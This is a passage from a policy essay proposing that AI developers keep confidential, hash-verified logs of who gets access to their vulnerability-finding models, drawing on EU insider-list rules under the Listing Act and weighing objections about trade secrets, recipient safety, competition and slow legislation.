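Developers are likely to object that even a confidential list reveals trade secrets, such as who their customers are and what their models can find. But a list of people working on a secret company takeover is at least as sensitive, and companies in the EU already have to give such lists to their regulator on request. The regulator receiving a developer's list would seldom need to see the exploits.

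The recipients' safety is a stronger objection, but mainly to a public list, which could help thieves find valuable logins. The new insider-list templates show that a law can reduce this sort of risk by requiring less personal information.

Competition is a reason for a law that covers every developer, because if only one keeps a strict log, its rivals can offer customers less paperwork. Companies without access also have an interest in knowing that a competitor has it, given how many more flaws the Glasswing firms disclosed. They do not need a full public list for this, because a regulator could read the log, including the refusals, and investigate if a developer seemed to be favouring its investors. Small developers would need lighter rules. EU law already lets some smaller listed companies list only people with regular access to inside information.

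A statute would be slow. The European Commission proposed the Listing Act in December 2022, and the shorter insider lists became compulsory three and a half years later. National laws can also diverge. The UK has not adopted the new EU format, so companies listed in both places now face two sets of requirements. A law on AI disclosures should therefore specify what information a log must contain and let the developer choose the layout.

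Developers can start sending the daily hashes before a law requires it, and a university or an auditing firm could store them. If a regulator later gained the power to demand the log, it could use the hashes to verify that nobody had altered the entries made before the law existed.
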